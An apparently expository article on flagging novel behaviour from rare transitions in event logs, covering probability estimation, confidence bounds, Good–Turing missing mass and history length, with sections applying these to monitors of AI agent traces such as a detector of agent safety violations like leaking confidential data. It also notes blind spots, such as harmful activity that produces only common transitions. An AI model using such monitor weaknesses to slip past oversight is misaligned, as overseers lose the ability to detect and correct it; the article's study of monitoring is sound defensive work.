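# Flagging novel behaviour from rare transitions in a finite log: estimating the probabilities and setting the cut-off

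## How a log of past transitions is used to flag new ones

An event log records what a system did, in order. Web servers, operating systems, industrial sensors and AI agents all produce such logs. An operator can use a log from a healthy period as a description of normal behaviour, and one of the simplest ways to do so is to count how often each pair of consecutive events occurs. A detector then flags any step in the live system that was rare or absent in that log. This technique is a form of anomaly detection, also called novelty detection, and it needs no examples of faults or attacks.

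### From log lines to a table of counts

Counting transitions requires a finite list of event types, which raw logs rarely provide. Server logs contain free text full of timestamps and identifiers, so two lines about the same kind of event are seldom identical. *LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026), a detector for server logs, therefore first uses a parser to map each line to a template, the wording that lines of one kind share. The parser reduced a file-system log with 575,061 sessions to 39 templates, and a supercomputer log to 1,300. Sensors produce numbers, so *An Efficient Anomaly Detection Framework for Wireless Sensor Networks Using Markov Process* (Mishra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of a temperature sensor into five bands and treats the current band as the event. Any such conversion discards information, and a detector that uses the converted data cannot flag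 a difference that the conversion removed.

The counting itself is easy to follow on a short example from Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. It consists of eight system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. Eight events in a row make seven transitions, where a transition is one step from the current state to the event that comes next. If the state is simply the last event, the counts are these:

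| Current state | close next | getrlimit next | mmap next | open next | read next | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| read | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| mmap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| getrlimit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row holds all the counts of what followed one state. Dividing a count by its row total gives the empirical frequency of the transition. If N(u, v) is the number of times event v followed state u, and n(u) is the number of visits to u that had a successor, then

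P(v | u) = N(u, v) / n(u).

The program went from mmap to close once in three visits to mmap, so that transition has an empirical frequency of 1/3, though an estimate based on one occurrence is not very reliable. The frequencies in a row add up to one. They show how often each next state follows the current one, regardless of how often the program reaches the current state, so a transition can account for most of its row and still be rare in the log as a whole.

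A table of this kind defines a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. The state can be the last event alone or the last two or three. How much the extra context helps varies between systems and can be measured by conditional entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the next event when the preceding ones are known. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) estimates this for the actions of AI agents. On SWE-agent, a set of traces from coding agents, the entropy was 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 after one action, 0.80 after two and 0.79 after three. The last action accounts for most of the drop, but the one before it removes about a quarter of the remaining entropy. On a second set, SWE-smith, the earlier action mattered less (0.63 bits after one action, 0.55 after two). Longer states also spread the same log over more rows of the table.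 With 50 event types, there are 50 one-event states and 2,500 possible two-event states.

### The rule

The basic rule compares the estimated probability of each new transition with a fixed number, the cut-off, which is often written θ:

flag the step from u to v if P(v | u) < θ.

Mishra and colleagues use exactly this rule with θ = 0.05. Their table for one temperature sensor, with S1 to S5 standing for the five bands, is small enough to check by eye. Here the possible next bands are sorted by how their probability compares with the cut-off:

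| Current band | Next bands above 0.05 | Next bands at exactly 0.05 | Next bands at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1 (0.60), S2 (0.30) | S3, S4 | S5 |
| S2 | S2 (0.70), S3 (0.15), S1 (0.10) | S4 | S5 |
| S3 | S3 (0.75), S2 (0.10), S4 (0.10) | S1 | S5 |
| S4 | S4 (0.70), S3 (0.20), S5 (0.10) | none | S1, S2 |
| S5 | S5 (0.85), S4 (0.15) | none | S1, S2, S3 |

With these figures, a cut-off of "below 0.05" flags only the eight steps with probability zero, so checking each step against a plain list of the transitions in the log would give the same result. Elsewhere, Mishra and colleagues treat a value of exactly 0.05 as potentially anomalous. If the cut-off is "at most 0.05", the detector flags four more steps, including those from S1 to S3 and from S1 to S4, which together make up a tenth of all normal steps out of S1. Mishra and colleagues list their fixed, manually chosen cut-off among the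 limitations of the work.

### Origins and present uses

The method comes from computer security. Most anomaly detectors of the early 1990s built profiles of human users and looked for behaviour that departed from them. Forrest and colleagues instead profiled programs, especially those that run with full privileges, and modelled their approach on how an immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from everything else. Their detector slid a short window along a trace of system calls and listed which calls followed each call at distances of one, two, three and so on. The list recorded whether a pair had occurred, but not how often.

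For the mail program sendmail, they traced 112 specially constructed messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the list had only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. If new pairs had kept appearing at a steady rate, the approach would have been useless because normal operation would have kept setting off the detector.

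In the eight-call example above, suppose the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Looking up to three positions ahead, Forrest and colleagues count four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. With the table of single steps, the same change produces one new transition out of seven, from open to open.

The 1996 paper suggested trying a Markov chain with expected frequencies next. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared plain lists with frequency-based and more elaborate models. *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities* (DuMouchel, 1999) tested whether new commands from a user's account fitted the transition table of that user's past commands.

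Ye, Li and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic Techniques for Intrusion Detection Based on Computer Audit Data*, applied a Markov chain to the security records of a Unix workstation. The workstation could produce 284 types of event, so the table of possible transitions had 80,656 cells. The training log held 1,613 normal events of only 11 types, so at most 121 of those cells could contain a count. Their detector multiplied the transition probabilities along the last 15 events, instead of judging each transition separately, and treated a low product as a sign of intrusion.

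Transition tables and methods derived from them are now used well outside that setting. Talukdar and colleagues combine a table of template transitions with two small neural networks to find faulty sessions in server logs. Mishra and colleagues use their five-band table to detect thermal spikes and failing hardware in sensor networks. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error in a training environment, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, flag steps of the deployed environment that would have been improbable in training. For AI agents, *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that classes a run as normal or abnormal from the agent's tool calls and their order. An operator can collect these at a network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The same kind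 of table can also be used to estimate how reliable an agent is, as in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits one to agent traces with success and failure as end states.

Talukdar and colleagues analyse an alarm from the supercomputer log that shows how transition counts improve on a plain list of permitted pairs. In normal data, a certain error message followed itself in 0.5% of cases; in the flagged window it did so in 55%. The list would not flag these repetitions, because the pair is on it, but a probability cut-off of 1% flags every one. The same window also contained too few of a routine transition between two informational messages, 12.5% against the usual 45%. No rule that examines one step at a time can detect this shortfall, because the missing transitions are not there to examine.

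### Rare, foreign and harmful

The rule detects transitions that were rare or absent in the training log. The operator usually wants to know whether something has gone wrong, which depends on whether a transition has harmful consequences. A third question is whether the transition is foreign, meaning that a process other than the one behind the log produced it. These three properties often occur together, which is why the rule is useful, but a transition can be rare, foreign or harmful without having the other two properties.

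Many rare transitions are native to the system and benign. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, includes a matrix of how often one tool call follows another. The low-frequency transitions often involve tools that agents seldom need, such as web search or diagram drawing, or result from technical failures that leave malformed entries in the log.

Foreign behaviour can also be harmless. When Forrest and colleagues compared ordinary Unix programs with the list they had built for sendmail, 8.9% of the sequences from ls, which lists files, were abnormal, as were 14.2% of those from ping, which checks a network connection. Successful attacks on sendmail produced between 0.3% and 4.2% at the same window length. The harmless programs scored higher than the attacks, presumably because sendmail still does much of its normal work while under attack. A mail-forwarding loop, which is a configuration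 mistake, scored 1.8%. Two intrusion attempts that failed because the system was already patched scored 0.4% and 1.7%. An operator could not use these percentages to rank the cases by how much they matter.

The method works worst on harmful behaviour that produces no rare transitions. For example, some attacks steal a file in the short interval after a privileged program creates it and before the program restricts access to it. The program makes only its normal calls during such an attack. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to detect these attacks, or intruders who use another user's account.

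Terms vary across the literature. In *Why 6?* (2002), Tan and Maxion call a sequence rare if it makes up at most 0.5% of the training data, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and foreign if it never occurs there. "Unseen" is a safer word than "foreign" because it leaves open where the sequence came from. A short log will miss a good deal of normal behaviour, and calling that behaviour "foreign" would wrongly suggest that it came from elsewhere.

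Prashant and colleagues define their target as a transition whose probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. This definition compares two processes and is close to what "foreign" means here. They add that in practice one would check whether the observed step had a low probability in training, which is a test of rarity. Every detector of this family substitutes rarity for foreignness in this way. The substitution leads to false alarms when a normal system takes an improbable step, and to misses when a foreign system takes common ones.

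### Two error rates

Two rates measure how often the substitution fails. The false positive rate is the share of normal transitions that the detector flags, and sensitivity is the share of foreign transitions that it flags. Neither rate gives the share of flagged transitions that are foreign, because that share also depends on how often foreign transitions occur.

Raising a cut-off on probability can only add flags, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. Ye and colleagues plot these two rates for a range of cut-offs, using intrusive events instead of foreign ones. The rates varied widely between their two decision trees, which are classifiers trained on labelled attacks. A tree that used one event at a time caught 81.5% of the 1,225 intrusive test events but also flagged 60.9% of the 1,406 normal ones, about 856 false alarms. A tree that used the mix of event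 types over the recent past caught 88.1% of the intrusive events and flagged 4.6% of the normal ones, about 65 false alarms.

A measured detection rate depends on what is used as foreign behaviour. DuMouchel inserted blocks of 100 commands from some users into the histories of others, and reported about 78% detection with about 6.6% false alarms. The inserted commands came from ordinary research users, so the 78% is the rate for detecting a different person, not an attacker. Ye and colleagues took their normal events from a simulation of a US Air Force system and their attacks from a workstation in their own laboratory, so some of the hits may reflect the change of machine. They argue that this is no concern because both machines ran the same operating system and recorded the same types of event, but two such machines can still differ in how often one type of event follows another.

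### An example log

Worked numbers need a log whose contents are known exactly. The example log is invented, and its state is the last event.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Transitions in the training log | 10,000 |
| Event types | 50 |
| Distinct transitions that occurred once | 60 |
| Distinct transitions that occurred twice | 25 |
| Distinct transitions that occurred three times | 15 |
| State A | 5,000 visits, 10 different successors, one of which occurred once |
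| State B | 4 visits, the same successor each time |
| Transitions per day in the live system | 50,000 |

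## How far the frequency of a rare transition can be trusted

One successor of state A in the example log occurred once in 5,000 visits, so its empirical frequency is 0.0002. An exact 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 0.000005 to 0.0011, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. The frequencies of common transitions are far more precise, but a detector that compares every frequency with the same cut-off takes no account of this difference.

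### Sampling error

Suppose that event v follows state u with probability p, independently on each visit. The chance that v does not follow on a given visit is 1 − p, so the chance that it never follows in n visits is

P(count = 0) = (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the expected count is np = 1. The probability of a count of zero is 37%, of exactly one also 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. Operators who recorded the same healthy system in different weeks could therefore estimate the same transition's probability as 0, 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.

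The count has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p), which gives the frequency a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In this case the standard error is 0.001, which sounds small but is as large as the probability itself. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

For a rare transition, the relative error depends almost entirely on the expected count. A relative error of 10% requires an expected count of 100, which at p = 0.001 means 100,000 visits. State A has 5,000 visits, so the expected count is 5 and the relative error is about 45%.

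Errors of this size often put a transition on the wrong side of a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.001, the detector flags any successor of A with a count below five. A successor whose true probability is 0.002, twice the cut-off, has a 3% chance of being flagged, and one whose true probability is 0.0005, half the cut-off, has an 11% chance of being accepted.

### Transitions with a count of zero

The standard error is no help when the count is zero, because putting the observed frequency into the formula gives an error of zero as well. The usual alternative is to find the largest probability that is still reasonably compatible with a zero count. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with small medical trials, derives this bound by setting the chance of a zero count equal to a small number α:

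(1 − p_max)^n = α, so p_max = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, this is an exact 95% upper bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

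| Visits to the state | Chance of missing a transition with p = 0.001 | Exact 95% upper bound after a zero count | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (state B) | 99.6% | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 97% | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 5,000 (state A) | 0.7% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

An unseen successor of A thus has a probability below 0.0006, at 95% confidence. The live system makes 50,000 transitions a day, about half of them from A, so a successor with a probability just under this bound would still occur about 15 times a day. For state B the bound is 0.53, so an event that never followed B in the log could follow it half the time.

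The bound applies to one successor chosen in advance, but a detector applies it to whichever successors are missing from the log. With 50 event types, there are many chances for a successor's true probability to exceed the bound. Setting α = 0.05/50 gives a bound that holds for all 50 at once, and raises the bound for A from 0.0006 to 0.0014.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The observed frequency is zero and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, while the known risk of the older agent was 0.15%. Neither 0 nor 1.8% is a sensible figure for choosing between the two agents. They start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the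 risk was before the data were collected. With a prior centred on the risk of the older agent, the estimate after 167 patients is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%.

When the count is zero, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near zero and one, are both common and meant to be neutral. For an unseen successor of B, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.17 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.10. For an unseen successor of A, they give 0.0002 and 0.0001, which still differ by a factor of two despite 5,000 visits. Both priors also put half their weight on probabilities above 0.5, but at most one of the 50 successors can have a probability that high.

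A second case from the same paper shows how using the bound as an estimate can mislead. A screening test for newborns had given about 13,000 correct negative results when it produced its first positive. The chance that the child had the disorder depends on the test's false positive rate. That chance is 1.8% with the rule-of-three value for the rate, 5.3% with an estimate based on expert opinion and the data, and 100% with the observed rate of zero. Similarly, using the upper bound for unseen transitions makes them look more normal than they probably are, while using a probability of zero treats every one of them as proof of a foreign process.

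### Each row has its own error

In all these formulas, n is the number of visits to one state. Only four of the 10,000 transitions in the example log start from B, and the other 9,996 do not make the row for B more accurate. To estimate a transition from A with p = 0.001 to within 10%, the operator needs 200,000 transitions, or four days of live traffic. For a transition from B with the same probability, the same accuracy would take 250 million transitions, or almost 14 years of traffic.

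In 1961 Patrick Billingsley described a construction that makes the separation between rows clear, and Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018) use it in their proofs in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*. Each state has its own deck of cards, and each card names a successor drawn according to that state's probabilities. The system moves by turning over the next card in its current state's deck. The resulting sequence has exactly the distribution of the Markov chain, and the cards in A's deck are independent of those in B's.

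The binomial formulas are still an approximation. In a log of fixed length, frequent returns to one state leave fewer visits for the others, so the number of visits to a state depends partly on the successors drawn. Wolfer and Kontorovich note that the counts of transitions out of a state, given its number of visits, are therefore not binomially distributed. A larger problem arises when the next event depends on more than the current state. For example, a single network failure may cause a retry loop to produce the same transition 20 consecutive times. Those 20 visits contain much less information than 20 independent ones, so the binomial formulas understate the error.

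Low counts are also biased. The frequencies in a row add up to one, but the true probabilities of the seen successors add up to less, because unseen successors have some probability too. Together, the frequencies of the seen successors are therefore too high by exactly the total probability of the unseen ones.

The overestimate is usually largest, in relative terms, for transitions that occurred once. Consider a state with 5,000 visits and 20 rare successors, each with a probability of 0.00005. On average, about 16 of them will be absent and four will occur once. Those four have a frequency of 0.0002, which is four times their true probability. The average frequency over all 20 is correct, but the log contains only the ones that occurred. A particular transition seen once can still have a true probability above its frequency. When many very rare transitions are possible, however, the frequencies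 of those seen once are too high on average, and the Good–Turing estimate corrects for this using the numbers of transitions seen once and twice.

### How long the log must be

Statisticians have worked out how much data it takes to learn a whole transition table. In *On Learning Markov Chains*, Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati (2018) distinguish prediction from estimation. Prediction requires probabilities only for the event after the end of the log, while estimation requires the entire table and is scored by its worst row. They measure error mainly by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the estimated probabilities in place of the true ones. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

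For prediction, the unavoidable worst-case error falls roughly as (log log n)/n, where n is now the length of the log. Rarely visited states add little to this error, because the log seldom ends in one. For estimation, if transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error for k states is log k at every log length, because however long the log is, some chain contains a state so rare that the log will probably miss it. With 50 states, the error is 3.9 nats, which is no better than the guarantee from treating all 50 successors as equally likely.

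To get a useful guarantee, Hao and colleagues assume that every transition has a probability of at least δ. The error in the worst row is then about

(k − 1)/(2nδ).

With k = 50 and δ = 0.001, an error of 0.1 nats requires about 245,000 transitions. Weighting each row by how often the system visits it gives an error of about k(k − 1)/(2n), so 12,250 transitions are enough. But the weighted average is the wrong measure for a novelty detector, because a foreign process may spend much of its time in states that normal operation seldom reaches. The assumption about δ is also a poor fit here, because it rules out transitions that a healthy system never makes, which are the ones a detector can flag most safely.

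Wolfer and Kontorovich do not need a minimum probability for each transition. They require the absolute errors in every row to add up to less than ε, and find that the log must have a length of about

d/(ε²π*),

where d is the number of states and π* is the share of time that the system spends in its rarest state. There is a further term for systems that are slow to move between different parts of their behaviour. They also prove that no method can do substantially better on the hardest chains. If B is the rarest state, its share is about 0.0004. With d = 50 and ε = 0.1, the expression gives 12.5 million transitions, or 250 days of live traffic, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

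Even this would not guarantee reliable estimates for rare transitions. Estimating a transition with p = 0.001 as zero adds only about 0.002 to the error of its row, well within a tolerance of 0.1. A tolerance of 0.001 would require 125 billion transitions. These figures describe the worst case, and a real system in which most states have only a few possible successors should need fewer. But the number needed would still depend on the rarest state, and an operator can do little about that except record for longer or change what counts as a state.

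### How much history a state should hold

With 50 event types and one event of history, the table has 2,500 cells, and the example log averages four transitions per cell. With two events of history, the table has 125,000 cells, more than 12 for every transition in the log. The 5,000 visits to A would then be split among as many as 50 rows. With an even split across 50 rows, each would have 100 visits, and the upper bound on the probability of an unseen successor would rise from 0.0006 to 0.03.

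A longer history can still be worth using despite this drawback. Eskin, Lee and Stolfo (2001) explain the trade-off in *Modeling System Calls for Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Window Sizes*. The same short sequence of system calls can occur at many points in a program, so it doesn't determine which call should come next. A long sequence is more likely to identify a single point, but it also spans more branches, so the log contains fewer examples of it.

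To choose the history length, they split each set of traces in two, fitted the table on one half, measured conditional entropy on the other, and then swapped the halves. For most of their seven sets, the entropy fell and then rose as the history grew, and the best length differed from program to program. The sets from an ftp server and a process-listing tool had no minimum because those programs behaved so regularly. Lengths with lower entropy generally also gave better detection.

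A single history length for the whole program is a compromise, so Eskin and colleagues also built a model whose history varies with the context and can skip events. For example, a program may call ioctl, mmap, then either open or close, then mmap and unlink. If the choice between open and close does not affect what follows, a wildcard in that position combines the two sets of counts. In most cases this model detected intrusions better than fixed windows of three, five or seven calls. The comparison is limited because each program had only 1 to 26 intrusion traces.

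### Choosing the history length with a penalty

Another approach uses all the data for fitting and subtracts a penalty for the size of the table. It starts from the log-likelihood, which measures how well a table fits the log:

ℓ = Σ N(u, v) ln P(v | u).

The empirical frequencies are the values of P that maximise ℓ. Adding history can never reduce this maximum, because the larger table can always reproduce the smaller one by repeating its rows. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (Singer, Helic and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates the effect with clicks drawn at random from 26 states. The log-likelihood rose with every added step of history, even though past clicks had no influence on later ones.

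The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, offsets this with a charge for each free parameter:

AIC = 2q − 2ℓ,

where q is the number of parameters and the model with the lowest value wins. With m event types and h events of history, there are m^h rows. Each has m − 1 free parameters, because the last probability in a row follows from the others. For 50 event types, one event of history requires 2,450 parameters and two require 122,500. The larger model has the lower AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the difference, which is 120,050.

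AIC will select the shorter history for the example log, whatever transitions the log contains. The average loss under the one-event table is at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats per transition, so even a perfect model could gain no more than about 39,000 nats over 10,000 transitions, which is too little to offset the penalty for the extra parameters. A longer log could change the outcome. In the coding-agent traces described earlier, a second action of history reduced the entropy by 0.26 bits, or 0.18 nats. With a gain of that size and 50 event types, AIC would select the two-event history after about 670,000 transitions. These calculations count parameters for every possible history, but an operator who knows that most two-event histories cannot occur has reason to count fewer.

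The main alternative to AIC is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n, or 9.2 for 10,000 transitions. Singer and colleagues explain that AIC can choose too long a history no matter how much data there is, whereas BIC finds the right length if the log is long enough. BIC performs less well on small samples, as *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) also notes.

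The choice of event types can matter more than the choice of criterion. Singer and colleagues studied 10.8 million page visits, covering 360,417 distinct pages, from a game in which players move between Wikipedia pages by clicking links. The next page depends on the current one, because players can only follow links from the page they are on. Yet with pages as states, every method that accounted for the size of the table selected a model with no history. There were too few visits per page to justify a table of 130 billion cells.

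With each page replaced by one of 25 topics, the same clicks supported two steps of history, although AIC selected three. A second Wikipedia game with 15 topics also supported two steps, and visits to a news site with 17 categories supported three. When AIC or BIC selects a short history, the reason may therefore be too little data rather than a lack of memory in the system.

All of these methods have a further limitation for novelty detection. Likelihood and average entropy depend mostly on common transitions, because those supply most of the terms in the sum. A history that barely improves ordinary predictions may still be the only way to recognise a particular foreign sequence.

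### State design in traces of AI agents

The raw steps in agent traces, like the entries in server logs, must first be sorted into event types. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to propose categories for the agent's actions and their results. An algorithm then arranges the categorised traces in a tree and merges its nodes into a Markov chain. TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describes each step by features such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry. It then clusters similar steps, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are, and treats each cluster as a state.

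TraceToChain then uses AIC to compare a model with one step of history against a model with two. AIC accepted the one-step model for all 30 simulated sets of traces from a five-state chain with one step of memory, and rejected it for all 15 sets from a process with two steps of memory. A separate check that compared only how long runs took to succeed did not reject it for any of those 15. A model can therefore reproduce the overall timing of runs and still have the wrong transition structure, which matters for a detector that flags individual transitions because it depends on that structure.

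The method also gives an interval for every entry, which shows how precision varies between rows. In one of its tables, for an agent design called ReAct, the estimated probability of moving directly to success is 0.064 from the tool-call state (95% interval 0.039 to 0.094) and 0.057 from the waiting state (0.007 to 0.153). The estimates are nearly equal, but the second interval is more than twice as wide. All the tests of the method's fit use simulated traces, so whether real agents behave like chains with one step of memory remains open.

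Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, fitted a table to runs of an actual language model, Claude Sonnet, in a simulated environment. They wanted to predict safety violations, such as sending confidential data to an outside address, rather than to detect novelty. They describe an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These variables have five, four and three levels, which makes 60 combinations. Twelve rules reduce these to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

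The reduction greatly increases the average count per cell. The training data consisted of 2,375 transitions from 285 traces, which averages 95 transitions per cell in a five-by-five table but only 0.66 in a 60-by-60 table. The design also preserves some history without adding rows, because the first two variables record a maximum and never go down.

One step of history predicted the next risk level correctly in 75.3% of cases, two steps in 81.6% and three in 83.6%. A chi-squared test firmly rejected the assumption that one step is enough. Dhodapkar and Pishori still kept the one-step model, because a two-step version of their monitor detected the same share of violations (94.7%) with the same share of false alarms (11.8%). How much history to use therefore depends on whether the table is meant to predict the next risk level or to detect violations.

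Dhodapkar and Pishori also found that accuracy rose from 65.6% with 35 traces to 72.3% with 178, then levelled off at about 74%. They conclude that roughly 200 traces are enough for the five-level table. That is reasonable for common transitions, which determine the accuracy, but not for rare ones. An agent at the critical level stays there 93% of the time, whereas the estimated probability of a jump from mild to critical rounds to 0.00, with a 95% interval that reaches 0.01. If the cut-off were 0.005, the data would not show whether the probability of this jump is above or below it. The interval may also be too narrow, because it was calculated as if all steps were independent, although the traces come from only 40 tasks, each repeated several times.

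Removing a variable from the state can improve predictions but hide an important distinction. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed the sensitivity of the data, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, to 80.9%. They kept the variable because without it the table cannot distinguish running code on public data from running code with access to passwords.

The table also combines tasks with very different patterns. An agent at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps over all tasks, but the chance was 85% for research and communication tasks and below 5% for system administration and debugging. Using a separate table for each of the four task types avoids this mixing but leaves an average of only about 600 transitions per table.

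## Estimating how much normal behaviour the log has missed

The simplest novelty detector flags every transition that never occurred in the training log. Its false positive rate depends on how often the healthy system makes such transitions, and an operator can estimate this from the training log alone. For the example log, the estimate is 0.6%, or about 300 false alarms a day.

### Missing mass

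Let p(u, v) be the long-run share of all normal transitions that go from state u to event v. It equals the share of time that the system spends in u, multiplied by P(v | u). The missing mass adds up these shares over every transition with a count of zero:

M₀ = Σ p(u, v) over all (u, v) with N(u, v) = 0.

A detector that flags every transition absent from the log will flag a normal transition only if that transition's probability is included in this sum, so the detector's long-run false positive rate is M₀. This assumes that normal behaviour does not drift and that the operator does not add new transitions to the list of known ones.

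The number of empty cells in the table is a poor guide to M₀, because many of them may represent transitions that the system never makes, and these add nothing to M₀. The example log has 2,500 possible transitions, but just sixty missing ones with a probability of 0.0001 each would account for the whole 0.6%.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The operator cannot compute the sum directly, because the probabilities of the missing transitions are unknown. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem by treating each recorded transition in turn as if it were new. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

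Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short derivation for independent samples. Averaged over all logs of length n, the missing mass is the chance that one further transition would be absent from the log. To imitate this situation, remove one transition from the log and look for it among the other n − 1. It will be absent only if it was a singleton. Repeating the test for all n transitions finds one absence per singleton, so the estimate is

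M̂₀ = N₁/n,

where N₁ is the number of singletons. The example log has 60 singletons in 10,000 transitions, which gives 0.6%.

In the opening example of system calls, all seven transitions are different, so the estimate is 7/7, or 100%. This is sensible, because no transition has repeated yet and there is no reason to expect the next one to be familiar.

Each test compares a transition with a log of n − 1 entries, so the estimate is unbiased for a log one entry shorter than the real one. Missing mass can only shrink as a log grows, which makes the estimate very slightly too high on average.

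The same procedure works for transitions with a count of k. Removing one occurrence of a transition that occurred k + 1 times leaves k behind. If N_k is the number of distinct transitions that occurred exactly k times, then (k + 1)N_{k+1} of the n removals have this result, and the estimated total probability of all transitions seen exactly k times is

M̂_k = (k + 1)N_{k+1}/n.

| Count in the training log | Distinct transitions | Combined empirical frequency | Good–Turing estimate | Expected per day in the live system |
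|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0 | 0.60% | 300 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 250 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.50% | 0.45% | 225 |

The 60 singletons have a combined frequency of 0.6% but an estimated probability of 0.5%. Each has an average probability of about 0.000083 instead of 0.0001, which corrects the overestimate that affects low counts. The last column also shows that a stricter rule would produce more false alarms, about 550 a day if it flagged everything that occurred at most once and about 775 if it flagged everything that occurred at most twice.

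An operator may care more about some false alarms than others. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends the leave-one-out count to the missing mass within a fixed part of the table, with an error bound of the same order. If 12 of the 60 singletons in the example log involved a privileged command, unseen transitions of that kind would have an estimated combined probability of 0.12% and cause about 60 false alarms a day. The operator must choose the part of the table before looking at the log, because choosing it to include or avoid singletons would bias the estimate.

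### Accuracy when the samples are independent

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive the expected squared error of the estimate for independent samples. Leaving out terms that vanish faster than 1/n, it is the average over possible logs of

(1/n) × [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)].

With N₁ = 60 and N₂ = 25, this gives a typical error of 0.1 percentage points. A rough 95% range for the missing mass is then 0.4% to 0.8%, or 200 to 400 false alarms a day. That is precise enough for planning, even though the estimate rests on only 60 transitions.

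Guarantees that hold for every possible system are much weaker. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error of Good–Turing is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which for 10,000 samples means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. The error is close to this worst case when the system chooses uniformly among about 1.17n possibilities, because a large share of them is then always missing from the log. No method can have a worst-case squared error below about 0.25/n, or 0.5 percentage points here. An older bound by McAllester and Schapire limits the error to 79 percentage points with 95% confidence for 10,000 samples, which is useless for a missing mass near 0.6%.

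### Why single rows can mislead

Good–Turing returns zero when applied to state B alone, because all four visits to B had the same successor and so the row contains no singletons. The error formula also gives zero, because N₁ and N₂ are both zero. Yet the upper bound for an unseen successor of B is 0.53. The live system visits B about 20 times a day, so at that bound B alone would cause about ten false alarms a day.

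For state A, the estimate is 1/5,000, or 0.02%, which gives about five false alarms a day. The remaining 295 false alarms come from the other half of the traffic, where 59 singletons in 5,000 transitions give an estimate of 1.2%. A new transition from A is therefore much more unusual than a new transition elsewhere, but a detector that only checks a list treats both alike.

The average of the rows' estimates, weighted by each row's number of visits, is exactly N₁/n. The estimate for the whole log can therefore be accurate even when many rows have too few visits to give useful estimates of their own, because rows whose estimate of zero is too low are offset by rows in which a rare transition happened to occur once. An operator who needs a separate rate for each state has to combine states that are likely to behave similarly, or accept having no useful estimate for states like B.

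### Logs with bursts of repetition

The derivation above assumes that a removed transition is no more likely to appear in the rest of the log than a newly observed one would be. Retry loops break this assumption. Removing one of 20 consecutive repetitions leaves 19 others, so the estimate treats the transition as well known even if the log contains only one such burst.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) uses a "sticky" chain to show how large the resulting bias can be. At each step the chain repeats its current entry with probability 1 − p, and otherwise draws a new entry uniformly from k possibilities. Suppose p = 0.1, and both k and the length of the log are 10,000. The chain makes about 1,000 draws, which produce about 950 of the 10,000 equally likely entries, so the missing mass is about 90%. A step yields a singleton only if the chain makes a new draw both at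 that step and at the next, which has probability 0.01, and no other draw produces the same entry. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore about 0.9%, a hundredth of the true value.

A longer log does not remove this bias if the number of possible entries grows with it. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the estimate is at most p on average, because a singleton must differ from the entry before it, while the missing mass stays above 75% if k is large enough relative to n.

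### Removing a window

To correct the bias, they remove more than one entry at a time. Their windowed estimator, WingIt, works as follows:

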